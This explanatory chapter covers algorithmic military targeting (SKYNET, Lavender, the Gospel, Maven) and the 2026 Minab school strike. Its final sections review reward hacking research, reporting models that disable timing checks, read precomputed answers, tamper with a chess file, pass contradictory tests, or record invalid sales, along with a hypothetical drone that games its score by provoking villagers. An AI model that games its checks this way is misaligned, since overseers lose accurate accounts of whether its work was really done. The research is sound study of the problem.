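By 2023 the US had largely phased out signature strikes, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023). The underlying practice of attacking people without identifying them resumed in 2025, when US forces began destroying boats that they said were carrying drugs. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials had said in a briefing that they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels". U.S. Southern Command reported that, after 21 strikes, the Pentagon counted 82 dead and called them all "narco-terrorists". The Pentagon defended each strike as protecting the homeland from designated terrorist organisations.

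### SKYNET

People chose the signs used in signature strikes, and the next step was to have an algorithm find the signs. *SKYNET*, a leaked presentation from June 2012 that The Intercept published in 2015, describes a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan by analysts at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The analysts had records for about 55 million phone identifiers, seven of which they knew belonged to couriers. They wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways, even if those people had never called a courier.

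The analysts described each phone with 80 features of its movements and calls, including how much its user travelled. Couriers travelled more than most people. The analysts trained a classifier on six of the seven couriers and a random sample of 100,000 Pakistani phones, then tested whether it could pick out the seventh courier. They assumed that everyone in the random sample was innocent.

The first method averaged the couriers into one profile and looked for phones close to it. When set to miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18% at the same miss rate. The analysts then added more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

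Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a false positive rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. At 0.008%, the figure is still 4,400. The number of actual couriers is not publicly known. If there were 1,000, a made-up and probably generous figure, the better classifier would find 500 of them, and about one in ten of the people it flagged would be a courier. With the earlier classifier, it would be about one in 200.

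The analysts also looked at the 500 highest scorers among all 55 million. The NSA already had 21 of them under surveillance, while random selection would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that their method was working. The result shows that the scores were far from random, but the agency may have been watching those 21 because of the same travel habits that raised their scores. Among phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest scorer probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, a journalist identified on the slide as working for Al Jazeera. A reporter who covers militants has to travel to meet them, so his phone's movements can easily resemble a courier's.

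Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the project bad science. He said the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training. The slides describe holding each courier out, so that objection does not seem to apply. His stronger objection was that seven couriers are too few to learn from or to test on. A claim to have found half of them rests on three or four people. The NSA had also managed to identify these couriers, so they may well have been the careless ones. Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

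The slides call the findings preliminary and do not show that a score ever led to a strike. Jim Treinen, a security researcher whom SC Magazine also interviewed, expected human analysts to be making the final decisions, or at least said he "would hope so".

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of a military acting on such scores is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said the army changed its policy before it changed its technology. In earlier wars, it bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to establish each man's rank, his address and whether he was at home. After 7 October, by their account, the army made every member of Hamas's military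 wing such a target, including tens of thousands of junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

The officers said Lavender filled the gap. It used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the features of known operatives and looked for them in the rest of the population. Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable method as "positive unlabeled learning", based on a presentation by a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The training data for this method include some confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has established, but no confirmed civilians.

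Lavender's features are not public, but a 2021 book by the unit's commander describes a very similar "target machine". Its example features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The last two might pick out cautious people in peacetime. But when a war drives most people from their homes, nearly everyone changes address, and one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time". A machine that relied on these features would produce more false alarms just when the army began using it to choose targets.

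According to the officers, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that it was a man. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a flagged man entered his family home.

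The 90% figure is the share of flagged people whom Lavender identified correctly, which is the quantity the formula calculates. It does not mean that Lavender flagged 10% of civilians, which would have put more than 200,000 people on the list. If the figure held for all 37,000 people flagged, the false-alarm rate was below 0.2%, which is impressive for a classifier and close to what the NSA reported for its first random forest. But Lavender would still have marked about 3,700 people with no affiliation with Hamas as targets, not counting anyone killed alongside them.

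There are also reasons to doubt that the accuracy figure held. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an army. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose phone habits then helped to define a "Hamas operative". On days without enough targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. Accuracy measured with one definition and one threshold is little guide to the accuracy of the list after either changes.

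According to B., the most common mistake happened when phones changed hands. A militant would give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would bomb whoever was carrying it, along with that person's family. The check for a man's voice could catch the error if the phone had gone to a wife, but not if it had gone to a brother.

The army also fixed in advance how many civilians it could kill along with each junior militant. One source put the limit at 15 and another at 20, and B. said that it rose and fell. The army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. The law of war asks commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack, which is a standard like the *Graham* test. A fixed allowance turns that standard into a rule that applies the same number to an explosives expert and a clerk.

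The Israeli military denies most of this. Its statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says the military uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also says the military's directives require analysts to check each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

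The two accounts conflict less over the written procedure than over what officers did. A directive can require an independent check, and a busy officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The military's claim that no system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the Unit 8200 presentation of February 2023, the officer described a machine learning tool for "finding new terrorists". It ranked people, and officers set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The officer did insist, as the military does now, that people make the final decisions.

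Outside researchers have not been able to test the rest. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools. It also objected to Lavender on legal grounds, because the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian and a suspicion score for every resident works against that presumption. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence suggested the tools were meant more for speed than for accuracy, but noted that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. There is less dispute about speed, since the military acknowledged in November 2023 that it was using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article held by the AI Incident Database.

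That acknowledgement fits the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which lists buildings, while Lavender lists people. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarises, said the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same learning method as Lavender. Its reported target categories include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

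If the reports about power targets are right, the Gospel had no specification error in that category, because it found the buildings that its controllers wanted to hit. Family deaths within the permitted number of civilian casualties were not specification errors either. A better proxy would have saved the man with a borrowed phone, but protecting a family that lived with a correctly identified militant required a different policy.

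### How Maven generates and ranks targets

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, has a wider job than Lavender. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone footage of Middle Eastern battlefields for possible militant hideouts. The company Palantir has since built it into a program that covers most of the work of planning a strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how American forces used it in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026:

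1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. It generates lists of targets by category, such as radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes or senior commanders, and ranks them by strategic importance.
3. For a chosen target, it finds the friendly unit best placed to attack and suggests a direction of attack and a weapon.
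4. Officers review the target and order the strike.
5. Afterwards it processes damage reports and produces a new list, within minutes.

Some of these categories are much easier for a machine to identify than membership is. A working radar station emits signals that sensors can detect, and few civilian objects look like a missile battery. Identifying a "senior commander" raises all the same difficulties as Lavender. Strategic importance is also a proxy, since no sensor measures how losing a site would affect an enemy's plans. The last step can limit what is learned from mistakes, because a damage report can confirm that a building has collapsed without showing whether it was the right one. A wrong target may therefore be removed from the list and counted as a success.

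It is not entirely clear how much of the target selection in Iran Maven did. Officials cited by Klare said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. They said fixed sites came from lists that human analysts had compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinised and reviewers checked again in the last day or two before a strike. In this account, language models had a supporting role, mainly scanning and summarising documents. Anthropic's Claude did that work until the government barred the company, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and others have since taken over.

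Maven has kept growing. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool built from software agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

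### Do these systems make fewer mistakes?

Supporters argue that software can process more evidence than people can, that it applies the same criteria to everyone, and that a human still approves each strike.

More evidence can make targeting more accurate. SKYNET's false-alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20 when the analysts added training examples. Before a US missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, human analysts overlooked public information showing that the building was a school. Albergotti contends that AI would probably not have missed it. But extra evidence helps less when it isn't independent. A man whose brother is in Hamas may share a phone contract, a chat group and an address with him. A classifier can count these as three separate signs, although all three result from the family relationship.

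B., who had lost people on 7 October, valued consistency and trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger do distort judgment, and a score does not change with an officer's mood. But in Gaza people set the threshold, the definition of an operative and the permitted number of deaths, and by the officers' account they changed all three under pressure for more targets. The machine then applied each change evenly to the whole population. Consistency also removes disagreement as a warning sign, because ten copies of one model will give the same result for a civil defence worker about whom ten analysts with different prejudices might disagree.

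Human approval could be the strongest of the three safeguards if reviewers have evidence that the machine lacked. Suppose analysts in the made-up territory review all 46,700 flags using such evidence, for example reports from informants, and approve 90% of the real members but only 10% of the others. That leaves 24,300 correct targets and 1,970 wrong ones, so the share correct rises from 58% to more than 92%. If the analysts see only the phone records that the machine used, they will probably approve most of the wrong flags too, since those people were flagged because their records look like a fighter's. Checking only that the target is male would also help less. Even if half of the wrong flags were women, removing them would raise the share correct only to 73%, because every innocent man on the list would still pass.

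Independent review takes time, which is what these systems are meant to save. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the same list would take more than six years without a day off. In Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". People also tend to check a machine less when they see that it is usually right.

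The little public evidence available does not support the claim that targeting software reduces civilian harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis, which the monitoring group Airwars also published as *Maven's dawn*, covers early use in Somalia, where civilian harm increased. The software may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the enemy's behaviour may also have changed. Maven was also much more limited then than it is now.

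Albergotti compares the question with self-driving cars, which have had some horrific accidents but, in his view, fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Cars can be compared by crashes per mile. The equivalent for targeting would be to compare wrong targets per hundred selected by people alone and by people using the software, in the same war and under the same definition of a target. The total number of errors also matters, because if software halves the error rate but lets an air force strike ten times as many targets, five times as many people die by mistake.

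An army could do much of this measurement itself. The Israeli officers' sample of several hundred names was a sensible start. A more useful version would ask reviewers to judge each person against the legal definition of a fighter, without seeing the score and using sources that the software did not have. It would also include people just below the threshold, and the army would repeat it whenever anyone changed the threshold or the definition.

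## Keeping target data current: the Minab school strike of 2026

A label in a target database describes a building as it was when somebody last checked it. If the building's use changes and nobody updates the label, a correct specification becomes a specification error. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, part of a naval base became the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, but American records still listed the building as military. Missiles struck the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran.

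The intended target was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same block. According to Just Security, the weapon was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships launch and that no other country in the war appears to have. Satellite images from 4 March show at least eight impact sites across the compound, and Human Rights Watch (2026) found damage consistent with direct hits on buildings. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the locations planners selected.

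People approved the target and launched the missiles, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon selecting targets from the same database would have found the same label.

Counts of the dead differ. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported the highest toll, 168 children and 14 adults (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

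### How the school kept its military label

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the base share one compound. By 2016 a fence separates them and the school has its own entrance. In an image from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the yard. Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites a CNN report of 7 July for these details.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which manages the Pentagon's main target databases, kept the building's old military coding. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to a press account that Human Rights Watch cites. Checking those coordinates against the database would not have exposed the error, because they could match the recorded building exactly even if the record was wrong about what the building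 was.

In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Bloomberg reported this in an article that the *Los Angeles Times* carried and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

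Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder notes that the *New York Times* reported the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the fence went up, and may already have shown the school as separate from the base. In that case, newer imagery would have helped only if someone had used it to check whether the building was still part of the base.

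The older of the two main databases, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies.

The military also keeps no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A former Pentagon official said in a TribLive report that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when the office shrank under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person doing this work, but gave no further details.

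### Warnings that commanders could bypass

CNN's sources said that both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

According to Yuan, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly just before the war and during its first weeks. Analysts began with "high-level" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and seemed to pose the most direct threat to US forces. When the bombing started, they had not updated many of the "low-level" targets, and some of the information was ten years old. The building in Minab was among these low-level targets.

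That order of work made sense for protecting American troops, because a mobile launcher can move within hours, while most naval bases still serve the same purpose a year later. The mistake was leaving the unchecked targets on the strike list. Suppose a team has 300 old targets and time to check only 100. It could postpone the other 200, but commanders who bypass the warning treat all 300 as if they had passed the check.

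US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, and The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

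The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander in a hurry can argue that there was no time for more checks. That argument looks weak here because the US and Israel chose when to begin the campaign, and Reuters found that the school had its own website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard).

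### What part AI played

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was more likely a common human mistake in wartime. That fits Albergotti's account in Semafor that fixed targets came from lists made by people. The dates also support this explanation, since the fence was up by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, and target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

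Accounts differ on what the language model in Maven did. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows that Claude picked the school.

Critics mainly worry about speed and volume. With Maven's help, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. He added that software now combines so much of the intelligence that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said civilian deaths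 often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies existing military tasks, he warned, "it can speed up that type of error".

Speed does not fully explain the error, because analysts had years before the war to correct the entry and did not. But it may well have taken away their last chance to do so. With fewer targets to supply, they might have reviewed the low-level ones before the bombing began. CNN reported that the pressure for targets came from Pentagon leaders. Maven made that demand easier to meet.

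According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal investigation had found excessive trust in AI, along with outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. This goes further than what officials said in March. Trust in AI could mean that officers accepted Maven's ranking of the target, or that they assumed the software had checked the underlying data. The second would be more serious, because a polished display can make a ten-year-old label look as current as a radar signal from the day before.

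### An investigation that stayed closed

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. The general submitted an initial report to the command in April, according to lawmakers.

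The military's damage assessment normally includes a third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered it by early July, which CNN's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. One US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the report was taking longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

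The delay had practical consequences during the war. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, although this could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision. A military that does not assess the effects of its AI tools cannot tell whether they are making things better or worse.

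Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Trump said that month that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News repeated that account in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

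### Checks that could have caught the error

Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features in their AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get those features. Even without the full report, the known failures suggest some features worth asking for.

One is an expiry date on each label. If a fraction $r$ of sites changes use each year, the share of labels that are wrong after $t$ years without an update is roughly

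$$1-(1-r)^t$$

This assumes that every label was right at the start and that no site changes back. With a made-up rate of 1% a year, about 96 of 1,000 labels would be wrong after ten years, compared with 10 after one year. Most of those 96 sites would probably not be schools, but the database would not show which ones were.

An expiry date works only if renewing the label requires somebody to look at the site again. Otherwise, a hurried officer could extend 500 labels with one click. The system could require a recent image and a named analyst's statement of what the building is now used for. It should also store that statement in the target's own entry, since the earlier reviews of the Minab building never led to an update there.

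An expired label should also block the strike. With only a warning, the strike goes ahead if nobody acts, as in automatic mode, whereas a hard stop holds the target back until somebody releases it, as in semi-automatic mode. But the commanders at Minab reportedly knew about the warnings and chose to bypass them, so a hard stop that they could lift on their own would probably have made little difference. The power to lift it would have to belong to somebody who had checked the building and was not responsible for filling the target list.

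Hard stops can delay strikes. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 planned targets and 400 of them have expired labels. If each takes three hours to check, 50 analysts working 12-hour days would need two days. These numbers are invented, and a real check might take much longer. Commanders could delay the campaign or begin with the 600 current targets. Waiting could make a strike less effective, since people and equipment might leave a base, but the building will still be there. Commanders would need a faster procedure for a launcher about to fire, but they should not be able to use that procedure for a fixed building simply because they are short of time.

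The analyst's note from 2019 shows why contrary evidence needs to be kept in one place. Every tool analysts use could send doubts about a site to that site's entry in the target database, where an unresolved doubt would put the target on hold. Software could also add public evidence. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps could find anomalies for people to review.

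An enemy could exploit such a system by putting up a fake school website for a missile depot, so when the system finds contrary evidence, it should refer the target to an analyst rather than automatically remove it from the list. In Minab, an analyst could have compared the school's website with the fence, the separate entrance and the people in the yard.

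## Training a machine by reward: how it can satisfy the measure and miss the purpose

People supplied both the curfew order at the fuel base and the military label for the school in Minab. Designers can also use reinforcement learning, in which they score a machine's behaviour instead of writing it out. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it repeats whatever led to high reward. The result is a policy, which gives an action for each situation the agent may meet.

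The method suits tasks, such as close-range air combat, in which people can recognise success but struggle to write down how to achieve it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that a simulated dogfight runs much faster than real time, which allows plenty of practice, and has fixed rules that designers can turn into rewards.

Designers still have to specify the score, which is a proxy for what the controller wants. This proxy can fail more systematically than one such as phone contacts, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour nobody thought of.

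### A patrol drone scored on threats

Suppose the fuel base gets an armed patrol drone, which its makers train in simulation. The drone earns one point for each "threat neutralised", meaning each person it shoots whom its camera software has labelled as armed. The commander wants to stop attackers without harming villagers, and counts each attacker stopped as plus one point and each villager shot as minus ten. The table gives made-up monthly results for four policies.

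| Policy | Attackers stopped | Villagers shot | Training score | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn people first, and shoot only those who attack | 9 (3 shot, 6 driven off) | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shoot everyone labelled as armed | 5 | 3 | 8 | −25 |
| Fly low over the village until armed residents come out, then shoot them | 2 | 12 | 14 | −118 |

The last policy gets the highest score, and the commander would be better off with a drone that never left the ground.

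Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

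In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the outcome worse. The drone's score meets the definition, because switching from warning people to shooting everyone labelled as armed raises the score from 3 to 8 and lowers the commander's value from 9 to −25.

Early training can hide the problem. A drone that progresses from staying on the ground to warning people scores higher and also serves its purpose better, so a commander who inspected it then would probably approve of the score. With further training, the drone would serve its purpose less well. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

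The obvious fix is to penalise shooting villagers, but the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of one point per villager, shooting everyone labelled as armed still scores 5 points, compared with 3 for warning people. With a penalty of two points, it scores only 2, so warning people scores higher. Designers of real training systems make similar adjustments by hand. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets penalties large enough that a simulated aircraft should end with a negative total if it destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary of the combat area.

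A penalty for shooting villagers also works only if the simulator labels them correctly. If the labels come from the drone's own camera software, a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle is labeled a threat, and the drone earns a point for shooting him, however large the penalty is.

### How often a proxy can go wrong

A proxy can safely leave some things out. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that are equally important to the owner. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, raising its score never makes the owner worse off. If it earns a point only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, though the owner would prefer the reverse. Roughly, a designer can omit details as long as together they matter less than any single detail the score includes.

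This leeway disappears when the robot may choose any policy, including ones that act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

A training score can rank policies in the same order as the commander does and still misrank a random mix of them. Suppose three patrol policies are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the commander, and the training score gives them 0, 2 and 10. A drone that flips a coin each morning between the worst policy and the best averages 5 on both measures. It therefore scores higher than the middle policy, 5 to 2, even though the middle policy is worth more to the commander, 6 to 5.

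The theorem does not mean that every reward will lead to disaster. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal, even one that training would never find. It also counts harmless cases, in which some behaviour would please the controller but score badly. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to happen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition that starts from a baseline, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under the baseline, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the baseline on the true reward. For a patrol drone, the baseline could be the soldiers who patrol now.

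The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to restrict the machine to a finite list of policies. Useful unhackable proxies then always exist, unless all the policies behave alike. A drone that can only choose among approved patrol routes and call a guard has far fewer ways to raise its score at the villagers' expense.

### Obeying, gaming and learning the wrong goal

A machine can miss its purpose without any training by reward, as the sentry gun did through literal obedience.

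In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a machine learns to earn points in ways its designers did not intend. The patrol drone learned to provoke the villagers because doing so raised its score, though nobody had told it to. The best-known historical case is an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016. The agent earned points for collecting power-ups along the course, and it learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of following the track. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published an extensive list of such cases. In another well-known case, a robot being trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so the model that judged its performance recorded a success. The remedy is to change the score or limit what the agent can do.

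Even when the score is right, an agent can learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent had to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

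The patrol drone could fail in the same way if every simulated attacker came down the north road. In training, a drone that learned to shoot anyone on that road would score as well as one that learned to recognise attackers, but in use it would also shoot villagers taking the road to market. Changing the score would not help, because the score never rewarded shooting villagers. The makers would have to train the drone with villagers on the north road and attackers in other places too.

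Researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" inconsistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats them as synonyms but also lists specification gaming as one of six types of reward hacking. Anyone who compares published rates should check what each study counted.

### Language models that can describe the intent

The boat agent did not know what a race was, so it could not tell that it was missing the purpose of the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts it with modern language models, which can describe what their users want and still do something else. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. One task required o3 to write a fast program, and it wrote one that found the answer the scoring program had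 already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing check.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a second set, where the model could often see the whole scoring function, and on one task o3 did it in every run. After the code-speed task, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the story was contrived.

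METR also paid people more for higher scores on the same tasks, and it knows of only one who cheated in this way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in a single toy setting. They asked models to beat a strong chess program, and some reasoning models tampered with the file that stored the position instead of outplaying it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a much larger test, built from existing programming tasks. The researchers changed the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. Each model was instructed to follow the description, so it could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic tasks when the researchers had changed one expected answer, and 54% when they had added a contradictory test. On short, self-contained problems with one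 changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming in a study of eight settings. One tests whether a customer service model withholds the link to a rating form from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least often.

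The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained version gamed the specification more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

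Reward hacking in training may also affect a model's other behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its own models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite it as evidence that an exploitable reward can make a model more likely to sabotage code and to deceive people about its use of tools. If this happened in a weapon, a flaw in one training exercise could affect how it behaves in situations the exercise never covered.

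### Telling a model not to cheat

Instructions help more in some settings than METR's results suggest. On the short ImpossibleBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On the realistic tasks, a strict prompt reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

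Letting models hand the problem to a person greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models. Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a message asking for human intervention when they found an error in the task, and GPT-5's rate of gaming fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that offering an alternative to gaming sharply reduced it in OpenAI's models and Grok, but not in the other models.

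More recent rates come from system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's tests. Anthropic released the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the online notes *Reward Hacking* list its results on tasks with no honest solution. The table shows these results beside the ImpossibleBench figures. Because the tests differ, the table is more useful for seeing the effect of each change than for comparing the companies.

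| Test | Model | Usual rate | Change | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% | Option to call a human | 9% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory tests | o3 | 49% | Option to call a human | 12% |
| Impossible programming problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | Prompt against hacking | 37.5% |
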